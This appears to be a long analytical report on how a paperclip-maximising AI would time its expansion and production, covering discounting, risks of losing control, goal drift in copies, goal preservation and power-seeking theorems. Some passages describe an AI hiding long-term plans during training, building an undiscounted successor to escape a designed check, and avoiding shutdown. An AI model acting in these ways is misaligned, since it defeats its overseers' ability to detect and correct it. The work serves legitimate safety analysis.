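Steve Rayhawk raised a stronger objection to the use of investment returns. Investors may prefer money now only because they can invest it and have more later, even if all they want is something they will buy in the distant future. They would behave just like people who value the future less in itself, but their discounting would last only as long as the investment opportunities did. Paul Christiano made the related point that physics won't allow a constant exponential return for ever, and that the post's own argument depends on this limit.

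If a maximiser took its discount rate $d$ from the return on its own expansion, the two rates would always be equal and every stopping date would look equally good. The switching rule works only if $d$ measures something besides the opportunity to grow, such as a preference for earlier paperclips.

### Why other kinds of discounting change the date

An exponential discounter sticks to its plan because, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) explains, how much it discounts a reward relative to one $k$ years earlier depends only on $k$, not on when it compares them. If a maximiser decides today that doubling its resources between years 100 and 110 is worth the delay, it will still think so in year 100.

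Under hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists and economists often use to describe people, a reward $t$ years away keeps the fraction $1/(1+kt)$ of its value, so each of the first few years of delay reduces its value much more than each later year does. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a familiar example. Many people would rather have \$110 in 31 days than \$100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day comes they would rather have the \$100 immediately.

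The same reversal can change when a maximiser switches from expanding to producing. Suppose $k$ is 0.2 and the maximiser can either start producing in year 100 or wait until year 110 and have twice the resources. Seen from year zero, starting in year 100 is worth $1/21$, or 0.048, and waiting is worth $2/23$, or 0.087, so it plans to wait. In year 100, starting immediately is worth 1 and waiting is worth $2/3$, so it starts producing then, ten years earlier than planned.

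Inconsistency can also make an agent delay for ever. Lattimore and Hutter describe one that cares only about the present step and the next. At each step it can collect a reward or move on to a slightly larger one, and the rewards run $1/2$, $2/3$, $3/4$ and so on. It always plans to collect at the next step, but when it gets there it prefers the larger reward one step later, so it moves on again and never collects anything. An exponential discounter facing the same choices does stop. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10%, its best plan is to move on twice and take the $3/4$.

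Hyperbolic discounting also fails to set a stopping date when the region grows at the speed of light. Judged from the start, the value of switching at $T$ is proportional to $T^3/(1+kT)$ in a sphere and $T^2/(1+kT)$ in a disc. Both keep rising as long as the region keeps growing, so there is no best date until the matter runs out. Paul Crowley, one of PhilGoetz's critics, mentioned a proposal to use hyperbolic discounting because it matches what people want, and observed that it wouldn't lead to the post's conclusion. He was right, but it brings back the original puzzle of when a maximiser would stop expanding.

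A machine that can rewrite itself might not keep time-inconsistent preferences for long. *Two stupid AI alignment ideas*, a post by a self-described non-specialist, describes an agent that values a reward one step away at a tenth of its full value and a reward two steps away at 0.09 of it. The agent prefers five units in two steps, which it values at 0.45, to one unit in one step, which it values at 0.1. It can predict that after the first step it will prefer the single unit, so it has a reason to change itself before then. An exponential discounter has no such reason, because its preference wouldn't reverse as the rewards got closer.

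The post concludes that the machine would remove its hyperbolic discounting, but it wouldn't have to become an exponential discounter. Rayhawk had argued that the usual proof of inconsistency covers only agents that always measure delay from the present. Two months later, Lattimore and Hutter proved that an agent is consistent if and only if it keeps the same relative weights for the same calendar dates, whatever pattern those weights follow. For example, a consistent agent could give full weight to every year before a fixed deadline and none to the years after it.

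So a hyperbolic maximiser could make itself consistent by rewriting itself to keep the discount weights it has that day. Its discount rate after $t$ years would then be $k/(1+kt)$, which falls over time and is always below $3/t$, the growth rate of an expanding sphere's volume. The machine would no longer revise its plan, but it would keep expanding until something other than discounting stopped it.

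PhilGoetz was therefore wrong to treat exponential discounting as the only consistent option. It is the only one for agents that always measure delay from the present, as *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) also states. Even for them, consistency is no reason to discount, because a rate of zero is consistent too. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019) adds that economists chose the exponential form because it was easy to work with, and that Paul Samuelson, who introduced it, stressed that its assumptions were arbitrary.

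### Can a maximiser adopt a discount rate to escape the puzzle?

Another objection to the reply that proposed discounting to solve Eugine_Nier's puzzle was that a paradox in a simple way of making decisions doesn't justify choosing a new utility function. If a maximiser values a paperclip in a million years exactly as much as one today, a discount rate would make its planning easier by changing its goal. It would then make fewer paperclips by its present standard, or make them at the wrong time, so it has no reason to accept the change.

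This objection is right about the agent. A maximiser that doesn't already discount has to solve the puzzle some other way, by planning for the limits of matter and time or by finding a better rule for comparing endless plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave PhilGoetz much the same answer: "Rational expected-utility-maximizing agents get to care about whatever the hell they want." PhilGoetz conceded that an agent could consistently care more about the distant future than about tomorrow, but doubted that anyone would build one.

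Some philosophers think a rational agent wouldn't discount for time at all. Greene defends zero discounting as the standard in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*. If that is right, a maximiser that discounts is irrational in one respect, but this wouldn't stop it from following the switching rule, because its behaviour depends on what its goal is, not on whether that goal is reasonable.

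Designers, by contrast, choose the goal. *Two stupid AI alignment ideas* suggests giving an AI under test a discount rate of about 35% an hour. Given a choice between stealing ten paperclips now and turning the whole Earth into $6\times10^{27}$ paperclips next week, the AI would steal the ten, because a week of discounting reduces the value of the larger number to about 0.0002 of a paperclip. The theft would reveal its intentions while people could still switch it off.

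Commenters on that post saw two problems. Such an AI would accept a plan that made a few paperclips immediately and destroyed the universe tomorrow. It would also have little reason to give its discount rate to any AI it built, as long as the new AI behaved as it wanted for the first few minutes. A successor without a discount rate could then expand indefinitely, so a high discount rate in the first AI doesn't guarantee that expansion ends early.

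Discounting can also give a maximiser a reason never to produce its target. In *Against discount rates*, Yudkowsky (2008) reports an argument by Shulman about an AI with a discount rate of 5% a year. If the same formula applies to the past, a paperclip made a century ago is worth about 150 of today's, and one made near the beginning of the universe is worth an astronomically large number. Even a tiny chance of time travel would then be reason enough for the maximiser to stop expanding and put all its resources into time travel research instead of paperclips.

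PhilGoetz suggested discounting by distance from the present in both directions when the same argument came up under the post. The commenter benelliott replied that this too would be inconsistent, because the present keeps moving. A designer could avoid the problem by giving no value to anything before the day the machine was switched on. The machine's weights would then be tied to fixed dates, which Lattimore and Hutter's result allows.

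A maximiser with no preference for earlier paperclips may still have a reason to hurry if it risks losing control. Lattimore and Hutter note that exponential discounting also describes an agent with a constant chance of dying at each step. A constant chance of losing control would therefore play the same role as $d$ in the switching rule.

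## How does the chance of losing control change the timing?

Whether a constant chance of losing control acts like a discount rate depends on what happens to the paperclips after control is lost. If the maximiser loses control at a constant hazard rate $h$ per year, it still has control after $T$ years with probability $e^{-hT}$. At 1% a year, it has a 37% chance of keeping control for one century and a 5% chance of keeping it for three. If the risk varies from year to year, the chance of keeping control is the product of the chances of keeping it through each year. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) proves this for an agent that acts in steps and might put its goal out of reach at any step.

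Suppose that paperclips already made survive whatever ends the maximiser's control. A plan to expand until year $T$ pays off only if control lasts until then, so its expected value is proportional to

$$V(T)=R(T)\,e^{-dT}\,e^{-hT}=R(T)\,e^{-(d+h)T}.$$

The hazard rate simply adds to the discount rate, and the maximiser should switch when its growth rate has fallen to $d+h$. For a sphere that expands at a fixed speed, this happens at

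$$T=\frac{3}{d+h}.$$

If a maximiser discounts at 1% a year, a 0.5% yearly chance of losing control makes it switch from expanding to producing its target in year 200 instead of year 300. A maximiser that doesn't discount switches in year 300 if its chance of losing control is 1% a year. These dates are the same whether it melts everything down at once or runs factories for as long as it keeps control.

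Without discounting, the maximiser switches from expansion to production at time $3/h$. Whatever the hazard rate $h$, it has only a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of keeping control until then, and if it loses control earlier it makes no paperclips. It accepts this risk because it cares only about the expected number of paperclips. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, switching in year 100 instead of year 300 would make it seven times as likely to produce any, but the expected number would be only 27% as large.

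### The optimal stopping paradox

Yuxi Liu argues in the forum post *An optimal stopping paradox* that a constant risk of ruin doesn't give a stopping date. In Liu's example, a company's value grows by the same amount every year, the company has the same chance of shutting down every year, and its owner has to decide when to sell. According to Liu, the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who waits at the start will wait for ever and get nothing. In a second example, Schrödinger wants to set a record for the longest-surviving cat. He has shut the cat in a box with an atom whose decay will kill it, and has to decide when to open the box.

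If the company gains $\beta$ in value each year and shuts down at rate $\alpha$, selling in year $t$ has expected value $\beta t e^{-\alpha t}$, which is highest at $t=1/\alpha$. Commenters on the post defended this ordinary answer. The owner's problem changes over time because a fixed yearly gain is a shrinking fraction of the company's value.

Suppose the company's value grows by £10,000 a year and it has a 1% chance of failing each year. In year 50 it is worth £500,000, so waiting another year adds £10,000 but carries an expected loss of about £5,000. In year 200 it is worth £2 million, and the expected loss from waiting is about £20,000, twice the gain. The gain and the expected loss are equal in year 100, when the company is worth £1 million. Someone who inherits the company when it is worth more than that should sell immediately.

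Liu considers several replies and rejects them all. Liu argues that discounting doesn't help, because waiting always brings some extra reward, however heavily the owner discounts it, while selling brings none. This leaves out the money that waiting puts at risk. An owner who also discounted at 1% a year would sell in year 50. Liu comes closest to accepting that the owner should pick the best date at the outset and stick to it, but thinks that sticking to it would be irrational once the date arrived. But an owner who reconsiders in year 100 finds that waiting no longer pays, so selling then is rational and the original plan needs no special commitment.

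Liu's description does fit a company that grows at a constant rate that is higher than its hazard rate. Waiting another year then always raises the expected value, but an owner who keeps waiting will eventually lose everything. A constant hazard rate therefore has the same weakness as a constant discount rate.

### What if a successor melts the paperclips down?

If the maximiser loses control, whoever takes over may want the metal. Whether the maximiser should hurry because of this depends on which of the three meanings of "as many paperclips as possible" is its goal.

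If the maximiser counts every paperclip ever made, what happens to them later does not matter and the rule stays the same. If it counts only the paperclips that exist at the end, it gains nothing by producing them early. A paperclip made in year 10 and one made in year 10,000 both survive only if the maximiser keeps control to the end, so the chance of losing control reduces the value of every plan by the same factor. The maximiser should then plan as if it could not lose control, and produce just before the deadline.

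A maximiser that counts paperclip-years still has reason to hurry. With a hazard of 1% a year, a paperclip lasts an average of a century, whenever it is made, before a successor melts it down, but a later paperclip is less likely to be made. Expected paperclip-years are therefore proportional to $R(T)e^{-hT}/h$, which is highest on the same date as before, although the total is much smaller than it would be if the paperclips outlived the maximiser.

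For a maximiser that doesn't discount, and whose future is long compared with $1/h$, the cases compare as follows.

| What the maximiser counts | If the paperclips survive the loss of control | If a successor melts them down |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips ever made | switch when growth falls to $h$ | switch when growth falls to $h$ |
| Paperclips that exist at the end | switch when growth falls to $h$ | the hazard doesn't affect the date |
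| Paperclip-years | switch when growth falls to $h$ | switch when growth falls to $h$ |

Even a small chance that the successor will leave the paperclips alone can almost eliminate this exception. Suppose the end is a million years away and the hazard of losing control is 0.1% a year. The chance of keeping control throughout is then $e^{-1000}$, or practically zero. If there is a 1% chance that the successor will leave the paperclips alone, nearly all the maximiser's expected score comes from that possibility. It should therefore switch at almost exactly the date it would choose if the paperclips were sure to survive.

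### When expansion changes the hazard

A maximiser with one solar system could lose everything to a single disaster, while one with a thousand is harder to destroy. Its hazard rate might therefore fall as it expands. Suppose the hazard in year $t$ is $k/t$, where $k$ is a constant. The chance that control lasts from year $t_0$ to year $T$ is then

$$\exp\left(-\int_{t_0}^{T}\frac{k}{t}\,dt\right)=\left(\frac{t_0}{T}\right)^{k}.$$

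Resources grow as $T^3$, so the expected value of switching at $T$ is proportional to $T^{3-k}$, which keeps rising for any $k$ below 3. If $k$ is 1, for example, the hazard is 1% in year 100 and 0.1% in year 1,000. The maximiser has a one in ten chance of lasting from year 100 to year 1,000, but its resources grow a thousandfold, so waiting multiplies the expected number of paperclips by 100. Each later tenfold increase in time multiplies it by 100 again.

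If $k$ is above 3, the maximiser should switch at once, because waiting reduces its chance of survival faster than it adds resources. The limit rises to 4 if it runs factories after the switch instead of melting everything down, because a lower hazard also lets the factories run longer.

Some risks, such as a flaw that every copy of the maximiser shares, probably wouldn't fall with size. Adding a constant hazard $h_0$ for these risks brings back a stopping date, at $(3-k)/h_0$. If $k$ is 1 and $h_0$ is 1% a year, the maximiser switches from expanding to producing its target in year 200.

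Expansion could also make control less secure. Suppose each star system the maximiser holds has a one in a billion chance per year of starting a revolt that spreads everywhere. Our part of the galaxy has about 0.004 stars per cubic light-year, so a sphere expanding at the speed of light contains about 4.6 million stars after 650 years. The hazard is then 0.46% a year, which equals the growth rate, so the maximiser should stop. A tiny risk at each star can therefore end expansion quite early if one failure can spread to the rest.

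### Losing one region at a time

Most disasters wouldn't spread like that. A supernova could wreck a few neighbouring star systems without affecting anything on the other side of the galaxy. Such losses would reduce the maximiser's growth but wouldn't end its control.

Suppose it loses a fraction $\ell$ of its regions each year and never gets them back, while its frontier keeps moving outwards. Its resources then change at the rate

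$$R'(t)=3ct^2-\ell R(t),$$

where $c$ depends on how densely matter is spread and how fast the frontier moves. The first term is new territory and the second is territory lost. At a loss rate of 1% a year, the maximiser still holds 54% of its sphere in year 300. If the same 1% were a chance of losing everything, it would have a 5% chance of holding the whole sphere and a 95% chance of holding nothing.

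Losing control of individual regions never alone gives the maximiser a reason to stop expanding, because new territory always more than makes up for the losses. In the long run, though, its resources grow as the square of time instead of the cube. A maximiser that also discounts at 1% a year would stop in year 300 if it loses nothing, about year 256 if it loses 1% of its regions each year, and year 150 if it has a 1% yearly chance of losing everything. To decide when to stop, it therefore needs to know how far failures spread as well as how common they are.

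### When the maximiser doesn't know the hazard

A maximiser that has just taken over a solar system has no record of how long control lasts. As years pass without disaster, it should become more confident that it is safe and use a lower hazard rate in its plans.

Suppose the maximiser starts out thinking that the hazard is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year. Its first-year estimate is the average, 5.5%. If it is still in control after a few decades, the hazard is probably 1%, because a 10% hazard would probably have ended its control by then. The table shows how the estimate changes under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities.

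| Year | Chance that the hazard is 10% | Estimated hazard per year | Growth rate of a sphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% | – |
| 10 | 29% | 3.6% | 30% |
| 25 | 10% | 1.9% | 12% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% | 6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 3% |

The best plan is to switch in year 300, exactly as if the hazard had been 1% all along. If the maximiser treated its first estimate of the hazard as fixed, it would switch at $3/0.055$, or in about year 55. But by then the estimate has fallen to little more than 1%, and expansion is still well worth the risk. Waiting until year 300 makes the expected number of paperclips 14 times as large, even though the maximiser has only a 2.5% chance of lasting that long.

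The economist Martin Weitzman made the same argument about uncertain interest rates, where the lowest plausible rate dominates over long periods. The effect is more troublesome for a maximiser, because the lowest plausible hazard might be zero. Suppose it thinks there is a one in a million chance that it is perfectly safe, and otherwise expects a hazard of 1% a year. Among early dates, switching in year 300 has the highest expected score. But if the sphere could keep growing, switching at any date after about year 11,000 would have a higher expected score, and the score would keep rising after that. Even a tiny chance of perfect safety therefore brings back the original puzzle, until the maximiser runs out of matter to expand into.

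### Rivals

Other civilisations could end the maximiser's control, although a distant one is more likely to limit its growth. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (Olson, 2017) models two civilisations that spread between galaxies at the same speed and do not want to share galaxies or fight over them. Whichever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, because self-copying spacecraft could fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to travel between galaxies. The boundary between the two territories is a hyperboloid, a surface that curves around the territory of the civilisation that started later.

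Suppose the latecomer sees the first civilisation just beginning to expand, 3 billion light-years away, and immediately starts expanding too. The first civilisation is already much larger than it looks, because its light took so long to arrive. By Olson's formula, the latecomer gets about 55% of the volume it could have reached alone if both expand at 30% of the speed of light, but only about 6% if both expand at 90%.

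Olson calculates that two rivals can block a latecomer's expansion in every direction. This happens if both rivals are 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, and all three expand faster than about 76% of the speed of light.

In this model a rival never takes anything the maximiser already holds, so it doesn't add to the hazard rate. But the maximiser still loses by delaying expansion, because it can never get a galaxy the rival reaches first. A maximiser that couldn't expand and produce at the same time would therefore have more reason to expand early. Once it met a boundary in every direction, it would gain nothing by expanding further, so it would have no reason to delay production in order to expand.

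If rivals could conquer territory, their arrival would be more like a deadline than a steady yearly risk. A maximiser that could see them coming could estimate the date and start production in time. This wouldn't help if it expected the rivals to melt the paperclips down and counted only those left at the end. Humans living inside its territory differ from these rivals because the maximiser would already have dealt with or contained them when it took control.

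### Copies whose goals drift

The maximiser could also lose control to its own copies. A probe at a distant star has to act without waiting for instructions, and over thousands of years its goal might change from making paperclips to something else.

Distance makes this hard to notice. A question sent across the Milky Way and its answer would take about 200,000 years. Between galaxies the expansion of the universe eventually cuts off contact altogether, and Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out how much of an expanding domain this affects. Let $v$ be the speed of expansion as a fraction of the speed of light, and let $n$ be the number of messages that a new colony and the home galaxy can exchange in turn. The fraction of the final volume in which at least $n$ messages are possible is

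$$\frac{1}{(1+vn)^3}.$$

If the maximiser expands at 26% of the speed of light, no message can ever get home from half of the volume it finally reaches. Close to the speed of light, that share rises to seven-eighths, and a message can be sent home and answered from only 1/27 of the volume. Nearby galaxies can communicate much more. The Milky Way could exchange roughly 2,770 messages with NGC 300, a large galaxy about 6 million light-years away. The expansion of the universe sets no such limit within a single galaxy or a cluster held together by gravity.

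Goal drift may do more harm to production than to expansion. Olson points out that expansion can continue even if every colony has different goals, as long as each has its own reason to settle the next galaxy. Production depends on the colonies still wanting the original target when it is time to make it, so the maximiser's descendants could fill the reachable universe without making any paperclips.

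Natural selection could also favour probes that care more about their own survival than about the goal. When production starts, loyal probes would turn themselves and their equipment into paperclips, while any disloyal ones would refuse. The survivors would take over whatever was left and perhaps start expanding again.

Natural selection needs differences that copies can inherit, however, and a careful designer could make these extremely rare. A probe could calculate a 256-bit checksum, a short number, from each new copy's program and compare it with the original's. A random error would have about one chance in $10^{77}$ of going unnoticed, so the probes would be likely to catch every one even if the maximiser built a copy for every star in the galaxy. Selection also needs many generations, but exponential copying can fill a large region in only a few. If each probe made a thousand copies,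 four generations would produce enough for the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars.

The point about generations is weaker than it looks, because probes also have to cover the distance. If each generation travels only ten light-years, a line of probes from the centre of the galaxy to its edge is 5,000 generations long. The checksum still protects against copying errors over that many generations, but not against a mistake in the original program, which every probe would copy, or against changes after copying. A probe that learns from experience has to change itself, and what it counts as a paperclip could change too.

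Selection also gives disloyal probes little advantage before production starts. A probe whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is only to survive both have reason to gather resources, so they behave in much the same way during expansion. That similarity makes disloyal probes hard to find, so a long expansion phase gives drift more time to build up unnoticed. The maximiser might discover the problem only when it ordered production to begin.

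### Would a rational agent keep its goal?

The maximiser might also change its goal deliberately, although the standard argument for goal stability rules this out. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent can drop its goal without ever violating this requirement, because it pursues the goal by suitable means until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards.

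A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* adapts one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she no longer cares about the wall. The paper's view implies that she was not instrumentally irrational at any point.

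The critic replies that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and chose something that would prevent it. Southan and colleagues anticipate this reply and agree that it is normally irrational to make sure you will later lack the means to your goal. But they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because you will then no longer want what you fail to achieve. The critic thinks Marian's irrationality lies in failing to take a necessary step while she still has the goal, rather than in the later failure, and that keeping the goal was one of the necessary steps.

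The critic's argument is stronger, at least for agents that plan. If Marian had thrown away her only tin of paint on the first evening, people would call it a mistake immediately. Throwing away the goal would leave the wall just as unpainted, so it is hard to see why it should be judged differently.

Other commenters distinguished two ways an agent could judge the future. It could judge every future year by the goal it has today, so that losing the goal counts as a loss. Or it could judge each year by whatever goal it will have then, in which case it would favour adopting a goal that is very easy to satisfy. Southan answered that the paper assumes neither, and that an agent could take its present goal into account while regarding that goal's failure as irrelevant in any future where it no longer has it.

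Seth Herd, another commenter, objected that a goal an agent doesn't mind losing is hardly a goal, since wanting something normally includes being moved to bring it about. Southan called this the right place to challenge the argument, but also stressed that the argument's conclusion is limited. The paper denies only that instrumental rationality by itself forbids an agent to give up its goals. Keeping a goal usually does help to achieve it, and an AI might protect its goals for other reasons, such as having been designed to care about the future as people do.

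The bias towards preserving desires that Gallow found points the other way, but it has exceptions. In one, an agent wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing it makes the agent want to press the right-hand button instead, and pressing the right-hand button restores the original desire. If the agent protected its original desire by pressing neither button, it would get no left-hand presses.

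A maximiser, as defined here, judges the future by its current goal, so it will protect that goal unless changing it would lead to more paperclips. The timing problem is a reason to doubt that every very capable agent that likes paperclips would be a maximiser, but it is not an objection to this report's concept of one.

The difference matters most to an agent that postpones production. An agent that loses interest in paperclips in year 200 leaves behind two centuries of output if it has been making them steadily, but none if it had planned to expand until year 300. A maximiser that saw a 0.5% yearly chance of its goal changing would add that to its other risks. If those risks totalled 1% a year and it had planned to switch to production in year 300, it would now switch in year 200. It would also use resources to guard its goal for as long as the reduction in risk was worth more to it than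 those resources.

An agent of the kind Southan describes would have no such reason to hurry. If it doesn't care whether a goal fails after being abandoned, the chance of abandoning its goal doesn't count against waiting, and it would keep to the later date. It would then be more likely than a true maximiser to spend centuries expanding and never make a paperclip.

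## How patient would such a system be?

A maximiser that discounts at 1% a year would stop expanding about 300 light-years from home, while one that discounts at 0.001% would fill the galaxy. A real system could resemble either, depending on where its discount rate comes from.

### Do patient agents end up with more?

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, a paper on why we see no aliens, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) expect advanced civilisations to have very long time horizons. Travel between stars takes so long that an impatient civilisation might never attempt it, so the civilisations that act on the largest scales would be the patient ones.

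How patient a maximiser must be depends on how much it takes over before producing its target. One that filled the galaxy first must have a discount rate below about 0.004% a year. Taking over a solar system might need only decades, so a maximiser with a discount rate of several per cent a year could find it worthwhile to do that first.

They also argue that a mature civilisation has probably removed most of the dangers that make heavy discounting sensible. This assumes that danger was the reason for discounting. If the maximiser's goal itself gives earlier paperclips more weight, greater safety does not change that preference.

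In *Re: Darwinian Extropy*, a message to an online mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) argued that selection among competing agents shapes their discount rates, which he called "evolutionarily endogenous". In his account, the agents whose rates best match the feasible growth rate come to dominate. Once a solar system is full and growth stops, agents with longer and longer time horizons take over, until colonising other stars becomes attractive.

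For example, suppose two investors earn the same return, and each spends a fraction of their wealth every year equal to their discount rate. This is the best policy for someone who gains equally from every doubling of consumption. One discounts at 1% and the other at 3%. If they start with equal wealth, the patient investor is about 22,000 times richer after 500 years, whatever the return.

Hanson's *Evolved Preferences* (1997) cites a model by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley in which selection among asexual reproducers favours the least possible discounting of the future. Selection favours more discounting among sexual reproducers, because a child carries only half of each parent's genes. *Evolution of time preference by natural selection* (1994) puts the resulting interest rate for humans at about 2% a year. A machine that copies itself whole lacks this reason to discount.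 Hanson expected our descendants to be very patient, but added that these models also predict growth as fast as possible.

Selection would favour more patient maximisers only once growth had slowed. While growth is 10% a year, a maximiser that discounts the future at 1% a year and one that discounts it at 3% both reinvest everything, so neither gains on the other. The first pulls ahead only after growth has fallen to 3% and the second has switched to production.

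The argument also depends on the kind of competition. *Evolution of Beliefs and Preferences*, an abstract that Hanson posted, describes a model in which discount rates and beliefs alone determine who survives, as long as markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. The result can fail in incomplete markets.

Dan Clemmensen had started the exchange by suggesting that a superintelligence might never leave its own star system. Clemmensen (1996) objected that Hanson assumed many competitors, whereas a single machine might own the whole system. Hanson replied that one mind can behave like a weighted average of parts with different preferences. He also asked what process would make every such machine impatient, since selection favours patience.

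That is a good answer to Clemmensen, who needed nearly all superintelligences to be impatient to explain why we see no aliens, but it doesn't show that any particular maximiser would be patient. If a single agent has won, selection can only have acted before it won, and the contest may have been short. Over ten years, an investor who discounts at 0.001% gets only about 10% ahead of one who discounts at 1%. A contest of that length might eliminate agents that discount at 50% a year, but it would hardly affect the rates that matter for filling a galaxy.

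### Would a fast mind be impatient?

Clemmensen's machine stayed in its home system because it thought so quickly. It might pack its mass into something like a neutron star and run several orders of magnitude faster. Any return from another star would then be too far in its subjective future to make up for the computing power it gave up by launching a probe.

The fast minds PhilGoetz described were impatient for the same reason, and faster minds would be even more impatient. If a mind ran a million times faster than ours and discounted at 1% for each year it experienced, it would value a paperclip made tomorrow at about a trillionth of one made now. Such an agent would have little reason to build a factory, and even less to build a starship.

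Hanson saw no reason why computer hardware should determine a discount rate, and this seems right for a paperclip maximiser. Thinking faster makes a wait feel longer, but the maximiser's goal concerns only paperclips. If that goal gives a paperclip in a thousand years the same weight as one today, a faster processor doesn't change the weighting.

Bostrom, who joined the discussion in September 1996, separated two ideas in Clemmensen's argument. Superintelligences might share the human bias towards the near future, or they might be deterred by opportunity cost, since material used in a probe can't be used for computing at home. The second idea works only if losing a little material would greatly reduce a machine's computing power while gaining a little would add almost nothing. Bostrom doubted this, because a probe would take up a tiny part of the machine's resources and could bring returns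 for billions of years. Clemmensen replied that the "computational discount rate" had only been an example.

Even an agent that discounts the future according to the time it experiences can avoid most of the loss from waiting by pausing itself, as Carl Shulman suggested. Sandberg and colleagues make the same argument, assuming the agent gives up nothing else by pausing. Suppose the agent discounts at 1% per experienced year and wakes for one day each century to check on its probes. It then experiences only about 27 years during a million years of expansion, which reduces the value of a paperclip by 24%.

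Discounting by experienced time hardly limits expansion for an agent that can pause, so Eugine_Nier's puzzle still applies until matter runs out or the risk of losing control becomes too great. That risk depends on calendar time, and pausing might increase it. Pausing also avoids the discount only if the probes' thinking doesn't count as the agent's experience. If a mind is spread over billions of machines running at different speeds, it isn't obvious how much time it has experienced. A designer who wanted the system to stay impatient would do better to discount by calendar time.

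### Would training make a system impatient?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in steps and receives rewards, and an algorithm adjusts it to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. The algorithm usually gives later rewards less weight by means of a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1. If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the total it tries to increase is

$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2r_2+\cdots$$

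With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value. If each step lasts a year, the discount rate is about 1% a year, but if each step lasts a second, a reward loses half its value in 69 seconds. A system that adopted this discount factor as its own preference would be impatient in the way Clemmensen described, because faster hardware would fit more steps into each year.

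A system trained with a discount factor need not adopt it. The factor is part of the training procedure, and engineers often choose it because it keeps the sum of future rewards finite and makes learning more stable. Suppose training consists of hour-long sessions in a simulated paperclip factory. One system cares only about paperclips made within the hour, and another cares about all future paperclips. If the best way to run the factory for an hour is the same for both, they will behave identically during training, so training can't favour one over the other.

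Training discourages patience when being patient lowers the system's reward. If the second system spent the hour building a factory that would open after the session ended, it would score badly, and the algorithm would make that behaviour less likely. A system that understood it was being trained might stay patient by scoring well in training and saving its long-term plans for later. Rewarding quick results gives some reason to expect impatience, but it isn't enough to predict what the system would do with a galaxy.

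A process that favours discounting the future can produce an agent that rejects it. Natural selection may have favoured discounting at about 2% a year in humans, but it also produced Frank Ramsey, who rejected discounting future wellbeing.

A goal about the near future, such as delivering milk within ten minutes, would make a system impatient more directly. But a machine with that goal would have no reason to take over a solar system unless it could do so soon enough to help with the delivery, so few maximisers that control a solar system would have such a goal.

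### What does the discount factor change?

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, take the discount factor as given and study how the best behaviour depends on it. They model agents that move between a finite number of states, each with a reward. They draw each state's reward independently from the same distribution, then work out which actions are best for most of the resulting goals.

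In a world without chance, the discount factor $\gamma$ can affect the best action only if the agent can face a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. For example, suppose the agent can go straight to a state with a reward of 0.9 or pass through a state with no reward to reach a reward of 1. It takes the smaller reward when $\gamma$ is below 0.9 and goes for the larger one when $\gamma$ is above 0.9. For every goal in a finite world, there is some value of $\gamma$ below 1 above which the best behaviour no longer changes.

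Patience also makes it more worthwhile to wait for a wider choice. Suppose one agent can immediately choose between two places to stay for ever, while another must first spend a step elsewhere but can then choose among three. If each place's reward per step is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the better of two places gives 2/3 per step on average and the best of three gives 3/4, but the step spent elsewhere gives only 1/2. The agent with three choices does better on average only if $\gamma$ is above 2/3.

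Their main result for farsighted agents extends this idea by showing that, when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the best behaviour for most goals leads towards the part of the world with more long-term options. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of eleven states, one of which represents being switched off. A sufficiently farsighted agent avoids that state for ten in eleven of the randomly drawn goals.

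A second theorem holds for every discount factor between 0 and 1, but it has a stricter condition. One action must open up a copy of everything the other action offers, and more. Without that condition, an impatient agent may prefer fewer options. In one counterexample with $\gamma=0.12$, the best route for about 91% of goals leads to the state with less power.

These theorems assume that the agent can see the whole state of the world and behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that trained systems rarely behave optimally. They believe that farsighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources, but they present this as an extrapolation. The results add little to the switching rule for a maximiser whose goal is already known. They are more useful for judging how common expansion would be among farsighted agents with other goals, but they don't establish how farsighted a trained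 system would be.

### What have researchers measured in language models?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) offered language models a choice between \$1,000 now and a sum from \$500 to \$30,000 after a delay of one month to five years. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model was as likely to choose as the immediate \$1,000. They fitted exponential and hyperbolic curves to these estimates, leaving out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

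Researchers found that a hyperbola closely matched the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while an exponential curve fitted poorly. Across the models they tested, the hyperbola fitted better and the exponential worse as capability increased. They concluded that larger models place considerable weight on future value, because a hyperbola falls more slowly than an exponential curve in the long run.

A model's answers about delays of up to five years are weak evidence for that conclusion, because discount curves that are similar over five years can differ greatly over longer periods. For example, a hyperbola and an exponential curve that both halve a reward's value after five years never differ by more than five percentage points within those five years. After 1,000 years, the reward keeps 0.5% of its value under the hyperbola, but only about $10^{-60}$ of it under the exponential.

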